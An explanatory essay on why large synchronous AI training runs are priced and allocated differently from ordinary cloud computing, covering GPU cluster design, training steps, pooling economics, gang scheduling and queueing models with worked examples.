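# Renting compute to train frontier AI models: why large synchronous runs are priced and allocated differently from ordinary cloud work

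## What is rented when a company rents a training cluster?

Cloud computing providers rent out computers over a network. They buy, house, power and repair the machines, and customers pay for the time they use. An ordinary cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of separate jobs, each a tiny share of the total load, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on power supply for AI data centres.

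Training a large AI model is a single job that runs across many GPUs (graphics processing units), the processors on which most AI models train. The term often covers similar AI chips as well. A run for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day, uses thousands of GPUs for weeks and costs millions of dollars, according to *FailBench* (2026), a study of how training systems cope with crashes. Developers that own too few GPUs rent them, usually at a price per GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Renting a cluster of 6,000 GPUs is different from renting 6,000 separate GPUs, partly because of how the machines are connected.

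### From one GPU to a connected cluster

A node is the smallest unit a provider normally rents out for training, and the unit it replaces when something breaks. It is a single server, often with eight GPUs. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes servers of this kind at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Each has eight GPUs with direct links between them, and four or eight network cards that connect it to other servers. Large jobs use GPUs in multiples of eight, so no two large jobs share a server.

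Newer hardware directly links larger groups of GPUs. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA lists 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second of network capacity for each GPU to communicate outside the rack, while the chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts each GPU's capacity inside the rack at 900 gigabytes a second. Each GPU can therefore exchange data nine times faster with the other 71 than with anything outside the rack, and engineers plan the whole layout of a training job around that difference.

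A connected cluster is many nodes on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta built for itself, with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. Each GPU has its own 800-gigabit connection to a "back-end" network, which carries traffic between GPUs through three levels of switches. This network uses remote direct memory access, which copies data from one machine's memory into another's without going through their operating systems. A separate, slower "front-end" network handles general traffic. The cluster also includes storage for the training data, ordinary servers that prepare it, and cooling equipment. Meta owns its cluster, but a company that rents one pays for the same parts.

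The company is also paying for GPUs that are close together. At Meta, the delay between two GPUs is seven times as long when they are in different racks of the same zone as when they share a rack, 15 times as long when they are in different zones, and 30 times as long when they are in neighbouring buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

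### One step of training

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and each round of adjustment is called a step. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's free manual on training with many GPUs, breaks the step into parts. In the simplest case, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model, and all the copies are identical when the step begins.

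1. Each GPU takes a different share of a batch of text and runs it through the model to get the model's predictions (the forward pass).
2. Each GPU works backwards from the errors to find, for every parameter, in which direction and how strongly a change would reduce them (the backward pass). These suggested changes are the gradients, and they differ from GPU to GPU, because each GPU worked on different text.
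3. The GPUs exchange gradients over the network and average them. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce.
4. Each GPU applies the same averaged change to its copy. The copies are identical again, and the next step can start.

The manual puts a typical recent batch at 4 to 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In its worked example, a batch of 4 million tokens is made up of 1,024 stretches of text, and each GPU can hold two at a time in memory. With 128 GPUs, each must do four rounds before the exchange. With 512, each does only one, so the step is much shorter. This is why developers want so many GPUs at once. However, Foreman (2026) explains in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, that past a certain batch size, adding copies of the model no longer speeds up training proportionately.

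In synchronous training, each step averages the gradients from every GPU. GPUs that finish early must wait for the slowest one, which sets the length of the step. Good software can hide part of the delay by sending the gradients of some layers while the GPU is still computing others, but this doesn't speed up a slow GPU. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step takes about 20 seconds in runs on up to roughly 100,000 GPUs. A three-week run would therefore repeat this wait some 90,000 times.

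Because the GPUs work in lockstep, their power draw rises and falls together. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while the GPUs compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate, switching between the two in milliseconds.

How much time goes on waiting for laggards? Lin and colleagues took records of 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance from early 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long every job would have taken had no GPU lagged behind its peers. By that estimate, stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Faulty machines were a minor cause. More often the software had divided the work unevenly, or one GPU had drawn a batch with longer texts in it, or a program had paused to tidy its memory. Meta's engineers go as far as slowing GPUs down on purpose. When a power panel nears its limit, Ardestani and colleagues write,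 they reduce power to every GPU on that panel together, since leaving each GPU or rack to manage its own power would create stragglers that hold up the entire job anyway. (A GPU that fails outright is worse than a slow one, because it usually stops the run.)

### Splitting a model that does not fit

The picture of one full copy per GPU breaks down quickly. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and related bookkeeping, by Hugging Face's arithmetic, and an H100, NVIDIA's standard training chip of a few years ago, holds 80. That makes at least 14 GPUs before any text arrives. Engineers therefore cut up both the model and the data, in several ways:

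- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch, as in the step above; a variant called sharding also spreads the stored copy over several GPUs, which fetch the pieces as they need them.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the large tables of numbers inside a single layer across GPUs.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to successive GPUs, and the batch moves through them in small portions, as on an assembly line.
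- Sequence or context parallelism divides one long text among several GPUs.
- Expert parallelism applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only a few of many sub-networks work on any given token, and places those sub-networks on different GPUs.

Large runs combine several of these, and the combination determines what data the network must carry and where. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange inside every layer, so Foreman advises keeping it within a node. Exchanges between whole copies of the model tolerate more delay, so Salpekar and colleagues put different copies in different buildings. The GPUs that share a copy have to be close together, and all the copies still have to synchronize at the end of each step.

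### Other work on the same chips

Everything so far describes pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining uses more GPUs per job than any other work AI companies do, and requires the tightest coupling between them. The same companies also rent GPUs for other work with less strict requirements.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on a software system for this phase, describes a mode that generates attempts in one pool of GPUs and trains on them in another. The generating pool pauses only to install new parameters, while the training pool takes whichever attempts have finished. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that linked the two pools over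 ordinary long-distance connections and came within 9% of the throughput of an ideal single-site cluster, largely by sending far less data at each update. The GPUs within a large training pool must still stay synchronized.

Researchers run experiments to test ideas before committing a big cluster to them. Most experiments are small. On the cluster that *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored, 95% of jobs were for a single GPU, but the other 5% used a disproportionate share of GPU time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found a similar split on a cluster that served one language-model project, where most jobs were small but large jobs used most of the GPU-hours. Counting jobs instead of GPU-hours therefore understates how much AI developers need large groups of GPUs working together.

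Inference is running a finished model for its users. Each user's question is independent of the others, so a company can put copies of the model in many places and add or remove them as demand changes. A single copy of a big model may still need dozens of GPUs, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* points out that these fit inside one rack, such as NVIDIA's, and so don't need the slower network outside it. Inference at scale therefore needs many small groups of tightly connected GPUs, while pretraining needs a single enormous group.

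A data centre can hold a very large number of GPUs and still be a poor training cluster. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI built, is one of the largest collections of GPUs in the world, with over 220,000 of several types. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, that mixture made it unsuitable for training xAI's own model, Grok, and its new tenant, Anthropic, uses it for inference.

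### Who sells, and on what terms

The longest-established sellers are the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting GPUs. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) gives two reasons they could enter the market. First, a GPU cloud does not need most of the databases and other software that a general cloud must offer. Second, the cost of a GPU server is mostly its purchase price, estimated at $7,025 a month against $1,871 for housing and running it, whereas for an ordinary server the two were similar. The hyperscalers' skill at running data centers cheaply was therefore less of an advantage, and newcomers mainly needed capital.

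AI companies have also become sellers of compute. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent the entire Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, a direct competitor, while xAI carried on at a second site (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). By November SpaceX was earning billions of dollars from renting computing capacity to AI companies, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Kitson's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026). Smaller developers appear to do the same more quietly, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which drew on conversations with brokers.

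Whoever the seller is, capacity comes in roughly three forms. On-demand capacity is rented by the hour, and the customer can start when a machine is free and stop at any time. Spot capacity is much cheaper, but the provider can take it back at any moment. Reserved capacity is set aside for one customer for a fixed period, and the customer pays for all of it, used or not.

Google Cloud offers spot discounts of up to 91%. It also has an intermediate option, "flex-start", in which customers wait until capacity is available, then keep it for up to seven days. Google separates "general" GPUs, for small training jobs and modest inference, from "clustered" GPUs, for large jobs that need machines close together. Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* states that on-demand resources are available only for general GPUs. Customers can book clustered GPUs through an online calendar for at most 90 days, with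 a limit of 80 virtual machines, or 640 GPUs at eight per machine. For longer reservations, Google tells customers to contact their account team.

### A sample bill

An example run uses 6,000 GPUs for three weeks. That is small next to Meta's 83,000, but it still takes 750 eight-GPU nodes, or 84 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The illustrative price here is $5.00 per GB300 chip-hour, which SemiAnalysis lists as the retail rate. Real contract prices vary a good deal with size, length and notice.

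21 days × 24 hours = 504 hours

6,000 GPUs × 504 hours = 3,024,000 GPU-hours

3,024,000 GPU-hours × $5.00 = $15.12 million

Every hour costs $30,000, whether the GPUs are computing or waiting for one another. If stragglers make the run 10% slower, it takes about 50 more hours and costs another $1.5 million.

Renting 100 GPUs for about three and a half years also comes to 3,024,000 GPU-hours and, at the same rate, $15.12 million. A provider could find 100 spare GPUs in almost any large data centre, but the three-week run needs 750 nodes on one fast network, all free at the same time and kept together for 21 days. Multiplying GPU-hours by a rate hides this difference, but Google's catalogue clearly reflects it. Providers have sold ordinary computing by the hour for years, without requiring notice or a commitment. Why can't a buyer with $15 million order 6,000 connected GPUs the same way and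 hand them back when the run is done?

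## Why does pooling make ordinary cloud computing cheap?

Providers can sell ordinary computing by the hour because their customers rarely all want it at once. A company that runs its own servers must own enough for its busiest hour. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a website that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. With 500 servers, the company pays for 12,000 server-hours a day and uses 7,200, so each useful hour costs about 1.7 times what it would on servers that were always busy. Demand for many services varies far more. The report puts typical peaks at two to ten times the average, and cites estimates that servers in data centres ran at only 5% to 20% of capacity.

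### Paying for the peak, earning on the average

A cloud provider must also build for a peak, but only the peak of its customers' combined demand. In *Surprising Scalability of Multitenancy*, Brooker (2023), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the problem as "paying for peak" and "earning on average". A system's cost grows with its peak load, while its revenue grows with its average load. Brooker adds that the relevant timescale for a peak depends on how fast the owner can add capacity. It may be seconds for a customer of an automatic service, and months or years for a company that builds data centres.

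Pooling, which engineers call statistical multiplexing, means serving many customers from shared capacity so that their peaks in demand partly cancel out. Brooker's first example is S3, Amazon's storage service, which keeps its customers' data on millions of hard disks. *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (Warfield, 2023) reports that a modern disk holds vastly more than an old one but still handles only about 120 random reads or writes a second, much the same as when S3 opened in 2006. The limit on a disk is therefore often the number of requests it can handle rather than the amount of data it can hold.

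Most storage customers are idle for long stretches and then make many requests at once. Amazon spreads each customer's data thinly over a large number of disks, so a genomics company that starts thousands of programs at once might draw on more than a million of them. Hardly anyone could afford to build a system that large for occasional bursts. Warfield, who works on S3, reports that the total demand of millions of customers is smooth and predictable, and that beyond a certain scale no single customer has much effect on its peak. According to Brooker, pooling lowers costs and, separately, lets each customer reach much higher peaks than it could pay for alone.

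The second example is Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short pieces of customers' code on request. *Firecracker*, a 2020 paper that Brooker co-wrote about the software underneath it, explains the costs. Lambda runs each piece of code in a "slot", a small virtual computer. An idle slot needs almost no processor time but still takes up memory, which makes up roughly 40% of the capital cost of a server. An idle slot should therefore cost Amazon roughly 40% as much as a busy one. Amazon can achieve this only if it sells the unused processor time to other customers, which means promising customers more in total than the machine could deliver if they all used it at once. The paper calls this practice, known as oversubscription, "fundamentally a statistical bet". Amazon sets a target, for example that code gets all the resources it needs 99.99% of the time, and must own enough machines to meet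 it.

Pooling fails when customers become busy at the same time. *Firecracker* warns that workloads from the same application get busy together, as if they were one workload, and that workloads from the same customer or industry do so to some extent. Amazon's software therefore spreads the slots for any one piece of code across many machines. This protects each machine from a surge by one customer, but it doesn't help when demand rises across the whole fleet.

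### How much does pooling save?

Suppose a provider has N customers, each with the same average demand and the same standard deviation, σ, which measures how far demand typically strays from its average. The correlation between any two customers' demands is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the demands are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step.

The variance of the total is the square of its standard deviation. To find it, add every customer's own variance, σ², and then a term for each pairing of one customer with another. There are N customers and, counting each pair in both directions, N(N−1) pairings, each of which adds ρσ². So:

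variance of total demand = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²

standard deviation of total demand = σ√(N + N(N−1)ρ)

The fluctuation is σ√N when ρ is 0, so a hundred times as many customers produce only ten times the fluctuation. It rises to σN when ρ is 1, growing in proportion to the number of customers.

Suppose a provider has 100 customers, each with an average demand of 100 units and a standard deviation of 100. Average total demand is 10,000 units. The provider builds enough capacity for the average plus three standard deviations, and each unit of capacity costs $1 an hour whether or not anyone uses it.

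| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the total | Capacity needed | Average share in use | Cost per unit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 77% | $1.30 |
| 0.2 | 4,561 | about 23,700 | 42% | $2.37 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 25% | $4.00 |

A customer that built its own capacity by the same rule would need 400 units, so 100 such customers would need 40,000. The last row has the same total because pooling saves nothing when demand is perfectly correlated.

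The middle row is more surprising, because even a weak correlation of 0.2 removes about 40% of the saving. To recover it, the provider needs customers whose busy periods differ, since adding more of the same sort barely helps. With 10,000 customers whose demand is correlated at 0.2, capacity must still be 2.34 times average demand, only slightly less than with 100. If their demand were uncorrelated, capacity would need to be only 1.03 times the average.

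The margin of peak demand above the average falls roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated workloads. In the example, it drops from 300% for one customer to 30% for 100, while the ratio of peak to average falls from 4 to 1.3 and can never go below 1. Brooker applies the square-root rule to the ratio, but strictly it holds only for the margin.

A margin of three standard deviations is also comfortable only if enormous surges are very rare. When they are, pooling 100 unrelated sources of demand cuts the cost of misjudging demand to a tenth of what it would be if each source were handled separately. For demand as extreme as one estimate for Amazon's book sales, the formula in Bimpikis and Markakis's *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand* implies that pooling cuts that cost only by about half. Demand for computing may differ from demand for books, but Brooker notes that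 real cloud workloads have higher spikes than the random arrivals in textbook models, and that one burst of use tends to lead to another.

### Newsboys, trams and tax returns

The mathematics of pooling predates cloud computing. *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979) studies a firm that must stock several locations before it knows what each will sell. Unsold stock and missed sales both cost the firm money. Eppen proved that one central stock is cheaper than separate ones, and that the saving depends on how correlated demand is across locations. If demand is uncorrelated and follows the same distribution at each location, the costs of the central stock grow only with the square root of the number of locations.

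Electricity companies applied the idea even earlier. In *Cloudonomics*, Weinman recalls how Samuel Insull, a pioneer of the American power industry, sought out factories, tram operators that needed power at rush hour, and households that wanted light in the morning and at night. When one customer's demand falls as another's rises, the two are negatively correlated, and a provider needs even less capacity than in the first row of the table.

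In 2009, Armbrust and colleagues named statistical multiplexing as one reason a cloud company could undercut a medium-sized data centre and still make a good profit. Harms and Yamartino (2010), in the Microsoft white paper *The Economics of the Cloud*, described why demand varies. Some variation is random, since people check their email at different moments. Demand also changes with the time of day and with each industry's busy season, which is before Christmas for shops and before 15 April for American tax firms. Customers also need different resources. A search engine needs a lot of processing and an email service a lot of storage, so the two can share servers well. Companies also misjudge their own growth, and one customer's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

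Random variation in demand is the easiest kind to remove. In the white paper's simulation, a pool of 1,000 servers could run at about 90% of capacity if demand varied only at random and work could move between machines instantly. Variation within an industry is harder to remove. Using web traffic as a stand-in, Harms and Yamartino found peaks of 1.5 to 10 times the average, depending on the industry. Nearly all of a retailer's systems peak together, so a cloud that served only retailers would need enough capacity for Christmas demand. They accept that even the largest public cloud can't remove variation that affects the entire market.

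Weinman concludes that the largest providers gain little more from pooling than much smaller ones. With 100 unrelated workloads, a provider is already within 10% of what an infinitely large one could achieve, and with 400 it is within 5%. A "community cloud" built for customers with correlated demand gains nothing from pooling at any size.

### A thousand machines for one hour

In the early years of cloud computing, Armbrust and colleagues wrote that renting 1,000 servers for one hour should cost no more than renting one server for 1,000 hours, a property they called "cost associativity". Amazon then charged 10 cents an hour for a basic virtual machine, so either choice cost $100. The machines started within two to five minutes, so a customer who rented 1,000 of them could have an answer in about an hour instead of about six weeks.

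The promise held well for some work, such as rendering films, which the animation studio Pixar did on Microsoft's cloud. Harms and Yamartino report that each frame took eight hours on a single processor, and a whole film would have taken 272 years. Processors can render different frames without waiting for one another, so adding machines shortens the job almost in proportion. Synchronous training is harder to divide up because its processors have to exchange data at every step.

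The data also has to reach the machines. Armbrust and colleagues describe a biology laboratory with 500 gigabytes of experimental data that would take 1,000 machine-hours to process. The laboratory's own 20 machines would take 50 hours. Amazon could do the job in one hour for $100, plus $50 in network fees, but sending the data over the laboratory's internet connection would take more than 55 hours, so the laboratory would finish sooner using its own machines.

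The provider must have 1,000 machines free when the customer asks, which is likely only if 1,000 is a small part of the pool and other customers are not making similar requests at the same time. It must also find other users for those machines soon afterwards. If the machines stood idle for four hours for every hour sold, a provider that needed 10 cents from every machine-hour would have to charge 50 cents for each hour it sold. Renting 1,000 machines for an hour would then cost $500 instead of $100. A provider can therefore offer the equal price only while pooling works.

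Armbrust and colleagues say that cloud computing gives customers an "illusion of infinite computing resources", and that a provider may charge a premium for taking on the risk of misjudged demand. One of their examples is Animoto, a start-up that could grow from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, when its service became popular on Facebook, because Amazon already had the servers.

The report's definition of cloud computing included how quickly customers could add machines. *A View of Cloud Computing*, a shorter version of the report, rules out a hosting company that needs four hours' notice to add machines for a public website, because traffic can rise faster than that. The longer report lists Intel's computing service of 2000–2001 among the failed attempts to sell computing like electricity, and notes that it required a negotiated contract and a commitment longer than an hour. By these standards,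 the connected GPUs that Google Cloud customers must book through a calendar would barely count as cloud computing.

### What cloud customers actually do

Total demand at a big provider is smooth, as the theory predicts. Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, examined four months of records from a major provider, very probably Microsoft, where three of the four authors worked. Prices stayed constant throughout, and customers paid by the minute, so they could save money by switching machines off. Even so, the number of rented machines in a region typically varied by only 2% to 3% over a day, and by less than 6% in every region.

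However, cancelling peaks explain less of this than the theory suggests, because most individual customers were steady too. In a random sample of 100, the median customer's use varied by 0.3% over a day. A few customers scaled up and down a great deal, but their spikes mostly disappeared in the total. The relationship between a customer's demand and its region's was positive on average but weak, and for many customers it was near zero or negative. Most customers rented machines and left them on. Kilcioglu and colleagues suggest that many had moved to the cloud with software written for a fixed set of servers, and that switching machines off would have saved too little to be worth the trouble.

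Processor use across a data centre swung by 15% to 20%, while the number of machines customers paid for swung by 2% to 6%. Processor use was higher on weekdays than at weekends, and highest around midday. Adding more customers of the same sort can't smooth out these swings, because their demand is correlated. The swings cost the provider little as long as customers pay for idle machines. If customers all switched off their idle machines at night, the provider would still need enough machines for midday, and the researchers expected that it might then have to charge more at busy times, as airlines and hotels do.

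A provider can also pool what customers leave unused inside the machines they rent. *Coach* (2025), a study of cloud virtual machines, found that fewer than 10% kept their processor use within a five-point band. Suppose a machine's processor use peaks at 75% in one part of the day, 30% in another and 55% in a third. A provider that knows the pattern can lend out 45 points of capacity in the second period and 20 in the third. Memory offers much less room because each machine's use of it stays within narrow bounds, and storage and network use behave similarly. Lambda has the same limitation because its idle slots give up their processor time but keep their memory.

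### Pooling and plain scale

Large clouds are also cheap for reasons unrelated to pooling, and a company with a single enormous job could get the same savings without sharing machines. Armbrust and colleagues cite 2006 estimates comparing a data centre of about 1,000 servers with one of about 50,000. The larger one paid $13 a month for a unit of network capacity that cost the smaller one $95, and $0.40 for a gigabyte of storage that cost the smaller one $2.20. Each administrator at the larger one looked after more than 1,000 servers, compared with about 140 at the smaller one. Harms and Yamartino also list hardware discounts of up to 30% and electricity at less than a quarter of the national average price.

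According to the white paper, a data centre of 100,000 servers costs 80% less to own and run than one of 1,000 for the same work. That figure combines pooling, bulk buying and the savings from serving many customers with one copy of a program, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also comes from Microsoft, which was selling cloud services at the time. But the white paper's simulation does limit how much smoothing out random demand can contribute. If 1,000 servers can already run at 90% of capacity when demand varies only at random, smoothing out the remaining randomness would cut costs by at most another 10%. Most of the 80% must come from elsewhere, whether from mixing industries and time zones or from plain scale.

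Weinman doubts that scale alone saves so much money. Large enterprises can buy the same equipment as cloud companies, probably at similar discounts, and anyone willing to build where electricity is cheap can benefit from it. Cheap power also matters less for GPU servers, because most of their cost is the purchase price.

Pooling lowers costs by keeping more of the provider's capacity in paid use. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that a company's own servers might run at 20% of capacity, while a data centre can usually reach 60% to 80% before response times suffer. Moving from 20% to 60% cuts the cost of each useful hour by two-thirds if the cost per server stays the same. A customer that rents an entire data centre can still benefit from bulk buying and cheap power, but the provider has no other customers there to use the machines when that one stops.

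## Why do large training runs gain little from pooling?

Large training runs gain little from pooling because they keep their GPUs busy almost constantly, leaving almost no idle time to sell to anyone else. A run also needs all its GPUs together, so it can't use scattered spare machines. AI companies may also want the newest chips in the same months, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

### A run with no quiet hours

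The most detailed public data on how steady training is comes from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, a paper by Li, Yang and colleagues for the 2026 OSDI conference, analyses six months of records from a cluster of 155,410 GPUs that 81 of the company's departments share. The records cover 14 million jobs, including training, experiments, "online" inference for users waiting for an answer, and "offline" inference, which processes large batches with no one waiting.

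Departments requested far more GPUs by day than late at night, for both training and online inference. But once allocated, GPUs in training jobs worked around the clock, while those serving users were busiest when the users were awake. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), also describes training as a more constant load than live serving.

According to Li and colleagues, the Alibaba records leave out pretraining of the largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. The largest generative AI job in the records used a little over 2,000 GPUs. The records therefore show how training behaves in a shared pool, which the largest runs mostly don't use.

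A customer whose demand never varied would need no spare capacity, so pooling would save nothing. A large training run's demand is steady only while the run lasts, and a provider needs months to add capacity. Over a 91-day quarter, a three-week run on 6,000 GPUs has average use of only 23% of its peak, so the provider needs someone else to rent the GPUs for the other ten weeks.

GPUs do pause within a run. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts communication at 30% to 50% of the time in ByteDance's production training. To sell those pauses, a provider would have to run another job on the same GPU. Alibaba lets several jobs share one GPU, but its departments rarely use the option. Jobs on the same GPU slow each other down, and large models leave little memory for a second job. In a synchronous run, a slowdown on one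 GPU would also delay all the others.

### All the GPUs or none

A website meant to run on 60 servers can start with 40 and add the rest later, but a synchronous training job needs all its GPUs at once. The scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) therefore starts the job only when every GPU it needs is free at the same time, a rule called all-or-nothing allocation or gang scheduling.

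*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of pretraining on 504 GPUs, gives the example of a job that needs 60 nodes. The scheduler assigns all 60 at once or leaves the entire request in the queue. If it assigned nodes as they became free, the early ones would sit idle, and the software that connects the GPUs would hang while it waited for the rest. Two partly assembled jobs could also block each other permanently, each holding nodes that the other needed. Restarting after a crash also requires all 60 nodes, and automatic restarts failed repeatedly when fewer were available.

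A job can wait a long time for a full set of GPUs, even on a cluster with plenty of unused computing power. On the 319-GPU university cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, the median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs, while the cluster was using 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Much of the unused capacity was in GPUs that small jobs had reserved but barely used, so all-or-nothing allocation explains only part of it.

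### How many servers can stand idle while jobs wait?

In textbook queueing models, each job occupies one server, so no server is idle while a job is waiting. In the multiserver-job model, each job instead needs a fixed number of servers at once and holds all of them until it finishes. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (Grosof, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2020) solves this model exactly for a mix of small and large jobs that start strictly in order of arrival.

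One of their illustrations has 30 servers, small jobs that need three each and large jobs that need ten. Four small jobs and one large one are running, which takes up 22 servers and leaves eight free. The next job in line is large, so it has to wait. Two of the small jobs behind it would fit, but they have to wait as well.

Those eight servers are "wasted", meaning idle while at least one job waits. Waste lowers the stability limit, the highest rate of arrivals the system can take before its queue grows without end. If there are n servers and an average job needs E[S] server-hours (servers multiplied by hours), the limit ought to be n/E[S] jobs an hour. With an average of W wasted servers when the system is at its limit, it is

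λ* = (n − W) / E[S]

The waste can exceed half the servers. Grosof and colleagues consider a system of 200 servers, where small jobs use one server each and large jobs last twice as long on average. When large jobs need 100 servers, the worst mix of small and large jobs wastes 77 servers, leaving 61% of capacity usable. When large jobs need all 200, the worst mix wastes 125 servers, leaving 37% usable. Only 1.3% of jobs in this mix are large, but they account for 84% of the work.

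A rough calculation shows where the capacity goes. Say that a large job averages one hour and a small one half an hour. About 76 small jobs then arrive, on average, between one large job and the next. They can all start as soon as the first large job ends, but the next large job can't begin until the very last of them has finished. Durations vary randomly, so a few small jobs run much longer than half an hour, and the last one takes about 2.17 hours on average. The full cycle lasts 3.17 hours:

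Capacity: 200 servers × 3.17 hours = 634 server-hours

Work done: (200 × 1) + (76 × 0.5) = 238 server-hours

Share in use: 238 ÷ 634 = about 37.5%

Nearly all the waste comes from emptying the machines before each large job. While the large job runs, every server is busy.

A bigger cluster doesn't help if the jobs grow with it. Wang, Xie and Harchol-Balter point out in *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs* (2020) that if every job needs half the servers, the cluster queues like one with two servers, however many it has. At 80% load, the standard queueing formula gives an arriving job a 71% chance of having to wait. If each job needed only a hundredth of the servers, the chance would be about 2%. The gain from pooling depends on how many jobs the cluster can run at once, and a cluster with 10,000 GPUs may have room for only one or two large training runs.

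For a mix of job sizes, Wang and colleagues proved that the queue stays under control whenever

load < 1 − (servers needed by the largest job ÷ total servers)

For a 6,000-GPU job, the formula guarantees stability up to 40% load on a 10,000-GPU cluster and up to 94% on a 100,000-GPU cluster. A cluster may well remain stable at higher loads.

Real clusters can avoid the worst results by not running jobs strictly in order of arrival, a rule under which some supercomputing centres saw use as low as 40%. Many centres let small jobs go ahead of a large one that is waiting, which fills gaps but can be unfair to the large job. In the two-class model, waste also shrinks towards zero when large jobs run much longer than small ones and divide evenly into the cluster, because the idle time while machines empty is then small compared with the long period of full use. A training run that lasts for weeks,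 on a cluster where other jobs last for hours, meets the first condition but may not meet the second.

### Making room on a 10,000-GPU cluster

Suppose a provider has 10,000 connected GPUs and two customers who each need 6,000 for a training run. Only one run fits at a time, so the other has to wait for it to finish. If the provider served only runs of this size, it could never have more than 60% of its GPUs in use. Smaller jobs can fill the other 4,000, provided the scheduler lets them start before the waiting run.

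Even the first customer may have to wait. Suppose smaller jobs already fill the cluster, each lasting 24 hours, with start times spread evenly over the day. The provider doesn't want to interrupt them, so it reserves a block of 6,000 GPUs and assigns no new work to each GPU once its current job finishes. Some GPUs become free at once and others after nearly a day. On average, each sits idle for 12 hours before the large run can begin.

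6,000 GPUs × 12 hours = 72,000 idle GPU-hours

At $5.00 a GPU-hour, the sample price used earlier, that is $360,000 of lost revenue. Whether it matters depends on the length of the run:

| Length of the 6,000-GPU run | GPU-hours in the run | Idle time from clearing, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 36,000 | 200% |
| 1 day | 144,000 | 50% |
| 3 days | 432,000 | 17% |
| 20 days | 2,880,000 | 2.5% |

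The time lost to clearing GPUs matters most for large, short runs. A provider that rented out 6,000 connected GPUs for six hours would lose twice as much time clearing them as it sold. The cloud's old promise of a thousand machines for one hour fails here, even though the customer only needs the GPUs to be free at the same time. For a 20-day run, clearing adds too little to explain much of a high price.

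The share doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, because it is half the length of the existing jobs divided by the length of the run. If the existing jobs lasted a week instead of a day, the idle time from clearing them would be 17.5% of a 20-day run. The estimate also leaves out idle time after the run, when 6,000 GPUs come free at once. Each day they wait for new jobs adds another 144,000 idle GPU-hours, or 5% of the run.

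ByteDance's experience suggests that clearing space for a large run can waste even less GPU time. He and colleagues describe a scheduler that makes room for pretraining jobs on a cluster of more than 2,000 nodes. In a simulation with real job records, the scheduler received notice at 18:00 that a run needing over 1,200 nodes, more than half the cluster, would start at 22:00. It then sent new jobs elsewhere unless it predicted they would finish before the run began. The share of nodes in use fell from 90% to below 50% over the four hours. If the fall was steady, the extra idle time came to roughly 15,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the GPU-hours in a run on 9,600 GPUs that lasts a month, as ByteDance's did.

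The scheduler needs an estimate of how long each job will last, and the people who submit jobs are bad at guessing. On the university cluster, only about 20% of the durations users requested were within a factor of two of the actual durations. ByteDance instead trained a model on four months of records to predict durations. Without the model, both waiting and idle time went up.

### Free GPUs in the wrong places

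A cluster can have enough free GPUs for a job and still be unable to run it. This problem is called fragmentation, and *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives a small example. Three nodes have three, five and two free GPUs, ten in total. A job needs two groups of four GPUs, and each group has to fit inside one node because its GPUs exchange data constantly. Only the node with five free GPUs has room for a group, so the job waits.

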